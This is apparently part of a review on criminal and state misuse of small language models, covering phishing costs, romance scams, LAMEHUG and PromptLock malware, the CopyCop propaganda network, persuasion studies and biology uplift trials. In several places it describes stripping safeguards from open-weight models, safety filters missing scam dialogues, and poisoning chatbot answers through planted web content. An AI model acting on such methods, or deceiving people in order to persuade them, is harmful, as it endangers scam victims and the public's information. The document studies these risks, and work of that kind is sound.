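where p is the chance of a click, q the chance that a click leads to money, and m the amount. With their values of 54%, 2.35% and $136, an email brings in $1.73. With the 10% click rate of the small models it would bring in 32 cents, still several times what it costs to write and send. But q comes from legitimate online marketing, because the team found no credible figure for crime. The estimate also leaves out the work needed to turn a click into money.

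### Whether writing was the hard part

Many scam emails offer a share of a stolen fortune and say openly that they come from Nigeria, although this is the best-known version of the fraud. If implausible text were holding scammers back, they could easily have named another country. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Cormac Herley, Microsoft Research, 2012) offers an explanation based on false positives, the people a scammer pursues without getting anything. Sending an email takes little effort, but dealing with people who reply takes time, and some of them drop out before paying. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that this uses more of the scammer's resources than any other part of the operation. An absurd story reduces that work because skeptical people never reply.

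In this example with invented numbers, a scammer writes to 100,000 people. Each victim pays $2,000, and each person who replies but never pays wastes $25 of the scammer's labor.

| Email | Replies | Victims | Income | Wasted labor | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $24,750 | −$4,750 |
| Absurd | 60 | 8 | $16,000 | $1,300 | $14,700 |

Here, better writing turns a profit into a loss. But if a model handles the conversations and each wasted one costs 50 cents, the plausible email earns more than the absurd one, $19,505 compared with $15,974. For this kind of fraud, a model is worth more for answering replies than for writing the first email.

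The argument is weaker when a victim only has to type a password into a fake page, since additional clicks create almost no extra work for the attacker. The university experiment suggests that better text helps in such cases. The attacker still needs working addresses, a way past the filters, and a way to turn a stolen password into money.

### Romance and investment scams

Long conversations are the main expense in romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone over weeks or months and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, using trafficked workers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, most of them survivors of this forced labor. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the scripted, text-based work of finding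 targets and winning their trust.

From late 2024 the team also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Running a private copy of a model would have avoided that risk, but these workers used chatbots through ordinary accounts.

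None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for access to a model, but that may depend on the model. If a conversation needs 1,000 replies and the model processes 5,000 tokens for each one, the conversation costs 55 cents at the assumed price of $0.11 per million tokens. It is unclear whether a small model could stay convincing for that long, because the team's experiment used closed models.

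In that experiment, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a person and the other was software running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Participants trusted the AI partner more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human's.

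The difference is large, but the comparison is rough. The two partners recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas.

Insiders consistently said that senior staff take over when it is time to extract the money. This stage requires improvisation, a working fake platform and a way to launder the proceeds, and the syndicates consider it too important to automate. One worker reported that a copy of the platform cost only a little over $200.

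Evidence about which models criminals use tends to overrepresent hosted ones, because private copies leave no company records. The interviews largely avoid this problem, and they still suggest that scammers use ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's 2024 report also says criminals have been slow to adopt AI and mostly use mainstream products. So far, convenience seems to have mattered more to fraudsters than freedom from safeguards. The safeguards gave them little reason to switch, since much of what a romance scammer asks for looks like ordinary friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular safety filters, and none detected any of their romance-baiting dialogues.

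### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

Malware can also call a language model while it runs. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) described one such program, LAMEHUG, in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The program reached government offices as an attachment to emails that impersonated ministry officials. The Hacker News (2025) reports that CERT-UA attributed it with medium confidence to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state.

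The program used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the same open-weight model that Wei and colleagues tested on hacking puzzles. According to MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs hacking techniques, the model wrote short commands to collect system information and documents from the infected computer.

Using a model to generate the commands added very little capability, because a competent programmer could have put the same commands in the malware beforehand. Generating them anew may make the malware harder for security software to recognize, because the wording can vary. But LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face, so it depended on a company that could cut off its access. A state-backed group could presumably have obtained a stronger model, so it seems that a mid-sized open-weight one was good enough for the task, or that the group was merely experimenting.

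PromptLock is a research prototype from New York University that the security company ESET mistook for criminal malware. In August 2025 ESET announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, meaning malware that locks or steals files and demands payment. ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, and had not seen the program in any real attack, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025). The company learned where the program came from two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

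The prototype used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI had released earlier that month. The model planned the attack and wrote the code as the program ran, a larger role than the model had in LAMEHUG. One complete run took about 23,000 tokens, or roughly $0.70 at commercial prices, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. At $0.11 per million tokens, it would cost a quarter of a cent. Neither program used its model to find new software flaws, which is a much harder task.

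The university said that such a system could carry out an attack even if the user couldn't code. That would help a newcomer more than an established gang, which already has working ransomware. But specialists built the prototype, so it isn't evidence of how far a newcomer would get alone. A newcomer would still have to get the program onto a victim's computer and collect the ransom.

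## Influence operations and political persuasion with small models

An influence operation is a covert campaign to change what people believe or how they vote, often run by one state against another through fake news sites and social media accounts. Like phishing, it needs large amounts of plausible text, but it also needs an audience, which is harder to get. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that language models would make such campaigns easier to scale, cheaper to personalize and harder to discover. By 2025 a Russian network was very likely writing its articles with a modified open-weight model, probably one with only eight billion parameters.

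### CopyCop

Researchers call the network CopyCop or Storm-1516. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, attributes the network's websites to John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy living in Russia. Dougan had support from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In the first nine months of 2025, the network set up at least 300 sites, most of them posing as local news outlets in Western countries.

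Most of what the sites publish is filler that a model has rewritten from real news outlets' articles, often with a pro-Russian slant. In 2024 the network published over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Recorded Future (2024) found more than 1,000 invented journalist profiles on 120 new sites. The filler makes a site look like a working newspaper. The operators then add a fabricated scoop based on a forged document, a deepfake video or an interview with an invented whistleblower. In March 2025 one site accused Ukraine's president of paying journalists to attack Donald Trump, citing a document that was almost certainly forged.

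Several pieces of evidence suggest that the network used a privately run model. It sometimes published the model's remarks along with the article, and one remark listed January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. The cutoff for Meta's Llama 3 8B is close to that, March 2023, and models often misstate their cutoffs slightly. At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" Llama model and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. Analysts also found a login page for a private chatbot on servers linked to Dougan, and a French television interview showed code for running a model locally. The US Treasury and *The Washington Post* had already reported that the GRU paid for the servers.

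Private hosting is therefore very likely, but the choice of model is less certain. Recorded Future named two modified versions of Llama as candidates largely because they were the most popular. In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers. Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that the leak includes a simulation of a program that Dougan built to spread AI-written articles in bulk.

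Dougan complained that Western models were biased, and told the roundtable that there were no very good models "to amplify Russian news". *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) gives another reason to leave hosted services, since a covert operation on someone else's servers risks exposure and a sudden shutdown. Other operators accept that risk. OpenAI banned a group of Russian ChatGPT accounts in the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Fake-Journalisten* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to help seven invented journalists place almost 100 pieces in real online media.

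The private model made embarrassing mistakes. One fake exclusive about Russian military plans ended with the model's note that it had aimed for a clear and concise summary. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's safeguards can weaken its ability to follow instructions, but the model's small size or careless checking could also explain the errors. A better model would probably make fewer of them, but the operators do not seem to have cared much about polish, since some of their sites still carried the website template's default name.

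Most of the text reached hardly anyone. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had carried none of the network's own fabrications by the time of the report, and nobody had mentioned those sites on social media. The fabrications spread much further. Recorded Future rates them on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far a campaign spreads, but not how many people believe it. They routinely reach category three, where a story spreads on several platforms, or four, where mainstream media pick it up. A few have reached five, where prominent people repeat it.

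CopyCop gets much of this reach from people who already have followings. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026) reports that the campaign relies on a network of influencers, who sometimes give it a large audience. Another Russian network, Portal Kombat, probably publishes more than CopyCop, but Recorded Future singles out CopyCop for how its stories reach wider audiences.

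### Model size and single messages

CopyCop's use of a small model leaves open whether a larger one would have persuaded more people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether larger models are more persuasive in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They had 24 models write 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words on ten US political issues, such as veterans' healthcare and affirmative action. They randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a model's message, a human's message or nothing, then asked how much they agreed with the position the messages supported.

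A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points on a 100-point scale. The gain from size followed a logarithmic curve:

**extra persuasion = 1.26 · ln(N₂ / N₁)**

where N₁ and N₂ are the parameter counts of the smaller and the larger model. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 1.26 × ln(10), or 2.9 points. The next 2.9 points would take 700 billion. Plotted against size, the curve rises steeply among the smallest models and then flattens.

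The team concluded that frontier models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. This somewhat overstates what the curve supports, since 2.9 points is half the average effect. Direct comparisons between models are better evidence for the conclusion. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 2 13B, both open-weight, persuaded people about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the best closed models in the test. No model was significantly more persuasive than the messages the researchers had written themselves.

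The team also looked for the reason that size helped. Of the message features it scored, the one that reliably predicted persuasion was whether the message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Length, readability, and moral and emotional language did not. Once the researchers adjusted for this predictor, the effect of size was no longer significant. The frontier models already had perfect scores on it, so further growth would add little if this explanation is right. The team had not planned this analysis in advance. It also had not trained any model to persuade, so specialized models could be more persuasive than the ones it tested.

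The capability threshold for persuading people with short political texts is roughly the ability to write a coherent argument for the intended side. Llama 2 13B came out in July 2023, before either of the two closed models in the comparison, so safeguards on those models could not have kept this ability from a propagandist.

### Conversations

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement, discussed it with a model that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. A conversation with GPT-4o persuaded people 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

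The team compared several ways of making the models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are presumably the same size and differ in their post-training, the work a developer does after a model's initial training on text. The difference in persuasion between them was larger than the 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in computing power is estimated to add. Among the closed models, size did not reliably predict persuasion.

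The persuasion training that worked used a reward model, a second model trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations to predict what would change a person's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A simpler method, fine-tuning on successful conversations, had no significant effect on persuasion.

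Reproducing this result would take more than a laptop and Llama, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's service and the training data came from conversations with thousands of paid participants. The small model also matched only an older version of GPT-4o, and the March 2025 version scored almost 12 points without persuasion training. However, open-weight models have improved a great deal since the experiments ended in May 2025, and an operator can now start from a much better one than Llama 3.1 8B.

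The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims, but the methods that produced more claims also tended to produce more false ones. The team checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the open-weight models. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

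The falsehoods may be a side effect rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. But a propagandist has no reason to mind the errors, so a small model's weaker factual knowledge is less of a handicap in propaganda than in laboratory work.

### Accounts that argue back

An operator could also use a model to run social media accounts that reply to people. Olejnik tested whether four small models can stay in character while doing this on consumer hardware. Three were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was the version of Gemini Nano that Google distributes with Chrome. The models played eight political characters, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter, in 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others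 to change their minds.

The four models produced 11,520 replies and never refused. Automated checks scored how well each reply fitted its character, and the typical score was just over 4 out of 5. The choice of character affected the scores more than the choice of model. Replies became more extreme when a model had to answer a counterargument. The share of strongly ideological replies from far-left and far-right characters rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%.

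Qwen3-30B, one of the four models under test, graded the replies for style and ideology, and no human read them for the study. The study therefore shows that small models can produce a steady supply of partisan replies without supervision, but not that anyone would find them convincing or even notice them. The models also had trouble with length, and at most a quarter of direct replies came close to the 300 characters requested.

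There is even less evidence about coordinated accounts. Schroeder and colleagues describe "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that work together and adjust their posts to gain engagement. Olejnik notes that this work is a conceptual model without measurements. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates AI-run campaigns at scale, but a simulation cannot establish how real users would respond.

There is better evidence that strong models have become very good at persuading people in one-on-one conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. Covert operations reportedly already use AI for two-way conversations with members of the public.

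### Whether a better model would reach more people

These results could mean that models became good enough to write propaganda years ago, so safeguards on new models change little. They could also mean that better models still improve personal targeting, conversation and accounts run by AI agents, so safeguards on those models still keep some capabilities from propagandists.

The evidence on personal targeting gives little support to the second reading. Telling the model about a person's views and background did not add more than one point in any of the conversation experiments. Tailoring seems to matter more in phishing, where it raised click rates by half or more, perhaps because making a message look relevant can get someone to click but doesn't change their political opinions.

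Conversation is a better candidate, because the effects are large and some models are clearly better at it than others. But an operator has to find people who will talk. Take GPT-4o's 41% advantage over a written message. To produce the same total change in opinion, a campaign needs

**1 / 1.41 = 0.71**

conversations for every person who would have read the message. A post can pass in front of a million people in an afternoon, and very few of them will then discuss housing policy with a stranger for nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck. Their participants did keep going for seven turns on average when only two were required, so people may find such conversations more engaging than one would expect. They were also being paid to take part in a survey, and nobody had to attract their attention first.

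The operations on record mostly get attention by borrowing someone else's audience or reputation, and better prose adds little to that. CopyCop uses influencers, and the Iranian operation got editors to accept its articles. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) describes a NewsGuard count of at least 906 fake reports that Russian campaigns published under the names of 163 real news outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. A smear that people would ignore from an anonymous account gets more attention with a broadcaster's logo on it.

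Chatbots may offer another way around the bottleneck. Many now search the web before answering, so an article that no human visits can still reach people through a chatbot's summary. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because mainstream media had barely covered them. On contested questions, both repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The rate would presumably be much lower on well-covered subjects.

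Russian operators are targeting chatbots. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a Moscow agency's leaked plans to shape chatbots' answers through Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. Dougan had also spoken openly about influencing AI models. If this works, CopyCop's filler can have influence even if people don't read it, and an eight-billion-parameter model is good enough to write it.

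The first reading therefore holds for articles, posts and short arguments. Safeguards on hosted models still help somewhat there, because a company that monitors its service can expose an operation, as OpenAI did with the Iranian one. Investigators of CopyCop, by contrast, had to piece together its methods from mistakes and leaks. The second reading remains plausible for agents that could spend months building an account's following or winning an editor's trust. This work would address the bottleneck and probably requires more skill than writing in character. None of these experiments measured whether a stronger model gains more followers than a weaker one.

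## Trials comparing language models with web search in biology

Phishing and propaganda require little more than text, but causing an outbreak also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Much of the relevant text is already in journals and on the web. Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether a language model adds anything. They give some people a model and internet access and others only internet access, set everyone the same task, and compare the results. Web search is the usual baseline because an attacker would have it anyway.

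### A modified Llama 2

An early test of an open-weight model had no such baseline. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants played bioterrorists who stated their aim openly, and had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Each used Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B side by side with a version that outside developers had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training and that the team had trained further on virology papers.

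Meta's version almost always refused to answer, while the modified version nearly always tried to. The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list of the information a person would need. No participant obtained all of it, though one came close. Participants lost a lot of time to invented facts and citations. Removing the safeguards cost about $200. The virology training cost another $20 and made no noticeable difference.

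The main criticism of this study is that it had no control group using only the internet. Every participant used both models and could also search the web. The researchers had compiled their list from online resources and scientific publications, so someone might have found the same information with a search engine. The study is good evidence that an open-weight model's refusals are cheap to remove, but it does not measure uplift over web search. Its warning about pandemics was an extrapolation to more capable models.

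### Attack plans at RAND and OpenAI

RAND, an American research organization, ran a trial that included the missing control group. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 groups plan a biological attack. According to Walsh (2024), each group had three people, there were four scenarios, and everyone had internet access. In each scenario, one group also had a chatbot and another had a different one, both using models from the summer of 2023. Participants could each spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

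Experts rated how workable the plans were, and the ratings did not differ significantly between groups with a chatbot and groups without one (p = 0.64). If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Some participants complained of refusals and vague answers, and one group said its model saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature.

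RAND concluded in its announcement that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thinks this may be overstated because the study tested only planning. The study also had only about four groups for each chatbot, so one unusually good or bad group could hide a real effect.

OpenAI published a larger study in the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It had 100 participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some used only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that refused fewer requests. Judges used a ten-point scale to score participants' answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.

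| Gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, because none of the gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. This correction deals with the problem that a study making many comparisons will find something by luck. If a researcher makes ten independent comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05 and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is

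**1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%**

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten comparisons must reach 0.005. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that this was too strict. The correction reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety study. The outcomes were also correlated, since accurate answers are more likely to be complete, and the correction is stricter than necessary for correlated outcomes.

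The criticism has merit, but a different test would not have made the gains larger. The best estimate was an improvement of less than one point on a ten-point scale, and the study was too small to determine whether the true improvement was closer to zero or two points.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Later trials of planning found larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists the earlier studies. In 2024, Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift. In May 2025, the company reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored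 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

Each condition had only eight to ten people, so one very good or very bad plan could noticeably change these ratios, and the published comparison has no significance test. Still, a ratio of 2.53 is hard to explain if models merely repeat what a search engine finds.

In a later trial, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction plan with Claude Opus 4.5 as without it. In 2026, Anthropic then tested Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants at the same level. They averaged 0.64 of the available points with the model and 0.37 without it, a significant difference and a ratio of 1.73. None of the plans was fully workable.

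The ratio fell as the models improved, probably because trained biologists already do well without help. When the control group scores 0.37, even perfect plans would give a ratio of at most 2.7. So these ratios cannot be used to rank the models.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Carrying out a plan takes practical skill, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of hands-on work. From June to August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked, including search engines' AI summaries. The models ran without safety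 classifiers, the separate filters that normally catch dangerous biology questions.

The five tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received goals rather than instructions and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. Their only training was safety training and four hours on using language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

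| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

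The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completing all three. Five people with only the internet did so, compared with four people with models. The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a value above 1 means that people with models succeeded at a higher rate.

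The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Participants who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were each reached by more people in the model group than in the other group. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. A Bonferroni correction for four tasks would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and this result would not meet it. OpenAI's critics would presumably consider that correction too strict here too.

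Two much smaller laboratory studies, both listed by Gupta and colleagues, are consistent with these results. An Anthropic study with eight people found no evidence of uplift. In a pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) with five people per group, the results tended to favor the group with AI.

### Why nine successes settle so little

The 95% interval for the main outcome, the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate with the internet alone, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with models halving the success rate (a ratio of 0.5), making no difference (1) or doubling it (2). If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a rate with models of between 1.6% and 17%.

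The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. A simple approximation for the uncertainty of a risk ratio, on a logarithmic scale, is

**standard error = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65**

The terms 1/4 and 1/5, which come from the numbers of successes, account for nearly all of the result, and the numbers of participants have little effect. This approximation gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.8, close to the one the team calculated with a more exact method.

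The team had expected many more successes. It had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 90% power with a one-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is about

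**n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with models. The planned rates give 72, close to the team's own figure of 75. But if p₁ is 6.6%, detecting a doubling takes about 350 people per group. By the team's own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would probably have missed an improvement of that size. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models handle dangerous biology questions, also notes that the high failure rates in both groups reduced the trial's power.

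Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that the tasks have something in common. It is still probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it indicates that a modest benefit is likely and a very large one is unlikely.

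### Novices with difficult questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), also published in February 2026, describes a trial done entirely on computers ("in silico"). It used several of the same models as the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The 57 participants were novices in biology. Ten without a scientific background answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, each either with models or with only the internet. The trial used eight sets of questions and tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

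Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, which rules out both no effect and a doubling. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had the internet but no models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less than the novices had.

The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found questions from two of the sets online. All the results on the multiple-choice and written questions come from ten people. The ratio also depends on how hard the questions are without help. Many questions listed four to ten statements and gave credit only for selecting exactly the true ones. Six statements allow 64 possible selections, so guessing almost never works. A rise from 5% to 21% gives a ratio of about four, although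 the person still gets most questions wrong.

Models alone often scored higher than novices who had access to them. Some participants evidently failed to get the models' best answers or replaced good answers with worse ones. A novice could therefore often have done well by copying the model's answer, which does not work in a laboratory.

### How both results can be true

Success in the laboratory requires knowing what to do and being able to do it:

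**P(success) = P(finds the procedure) × P(can carry it out)**

A question on a computer roughly tests whether a novice can find a procedure, often under time pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice correctly answers 15% of difficult questions with a search engine and 62% with a model. Over eight weeks, a novice with a search engine has time to read, watch videos and try again, so the gap in knowledge shrinks. Suppose also that only 8% of those who find the procedure can carry it out.

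| Invented example | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question in one sitting | 15% | 62% | 4.1 |
| Finds the procedure within eight weeks | 80% | 95% | 1.2 |
| Finds it and carries it out | 6.4% | 7.6% | 1.2 |

The difference in the last row is one additional success in a group of 77 people, which a trial of this size could not detect. The same model can therefore produce a fourfold gain on questions but almost no gain in laboratory work.

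Carrying out a procedure depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by watching and practicing rather than by reading, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or seeing whether cells look healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

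The disappointing result was due partly to mistakes in the models' answers, and not only to the need for tacit skill. The team had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires tacit skill, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and the evidence that models helped is strongest for this task. Models did not help with assembling DNA, which involved analyzing sequences and choosing the right fragments. For this task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong supplies, mistakes that better models may not make.

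*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. It recommends measuring separately how much a model helps with finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. It also distinguishes lone novices, who remain limited by physical work, from organized groups, which can combine the information with their members' skills. The laboratory trial provides little evidence about such groups because its participants were novices who worked alone.

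### Two trials from the second half of 2026

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published the largest planning trial in July 2026. It had 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon, 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. One group wrote a plan using a search engine, a second used an unreleased model, and a third started with the search engine and revised its plan with the model on another day. Each plan's scores came from four to six ratings by experts who did not know which plans had involved a model.

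The study found no material uplift in biology. It did find material uplift for radiological plans, so its method can detect an effect. To count as material, an improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, amount to at least 10% of the scale, and appear both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. A model that helped only with new plans would not meet this definition, so the biology result doesn't show that the model had no effect. Technical experts gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average 7% chance of leading to a successful release.

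In November 2026, Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, published a trial of its first release, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 people without scientific training who had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Like the trial with Llama 2, this one had no group with only web search.

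The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user scored 56 and the other nine averaged about 1. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no control group, so it cannot establish this, although the many zeros do suggest that most novices make little or no progress in five hours with either model.

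Refusals could also explain part of the difference. On the BioTIER test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. These refusals would not hinder an attacker who first removed them from the model.

### What the trials imply for older models

The RAND and OpenAI results do not show that every model from 2023 is harmless. The studies tested particular versions with particular tools, and RAND's participants ran into refusals. Someone with an open-weight model of similar ability can fine-tune it, connect it to a search engine and scientific papers, or put it in a scaffold that checks its answers. Both studies also had low statistical power, so they could have missed a real effect.

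Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes a trial of an open-weight model, Llama 3 405B. Teams of two spent six hours planning a biological or chemical attack, some with the model and others with only the internet. The model made no significant difference. This result is more relevant to someone choosing a model to download, but it covers only planning and predates newer ways of using the same weights.

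The laboratory trial supports a stronger inference about older models. Participants with access to the best models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, completed the core tasks no more often than those with only the internet. A weaker model would presumably have helped even less. It is therefore reasonable to expect Llama 2 or Llama 3 to give a novice at most a modest benefit in laboratory work, though the trial does not prove that the benefit would be zero.

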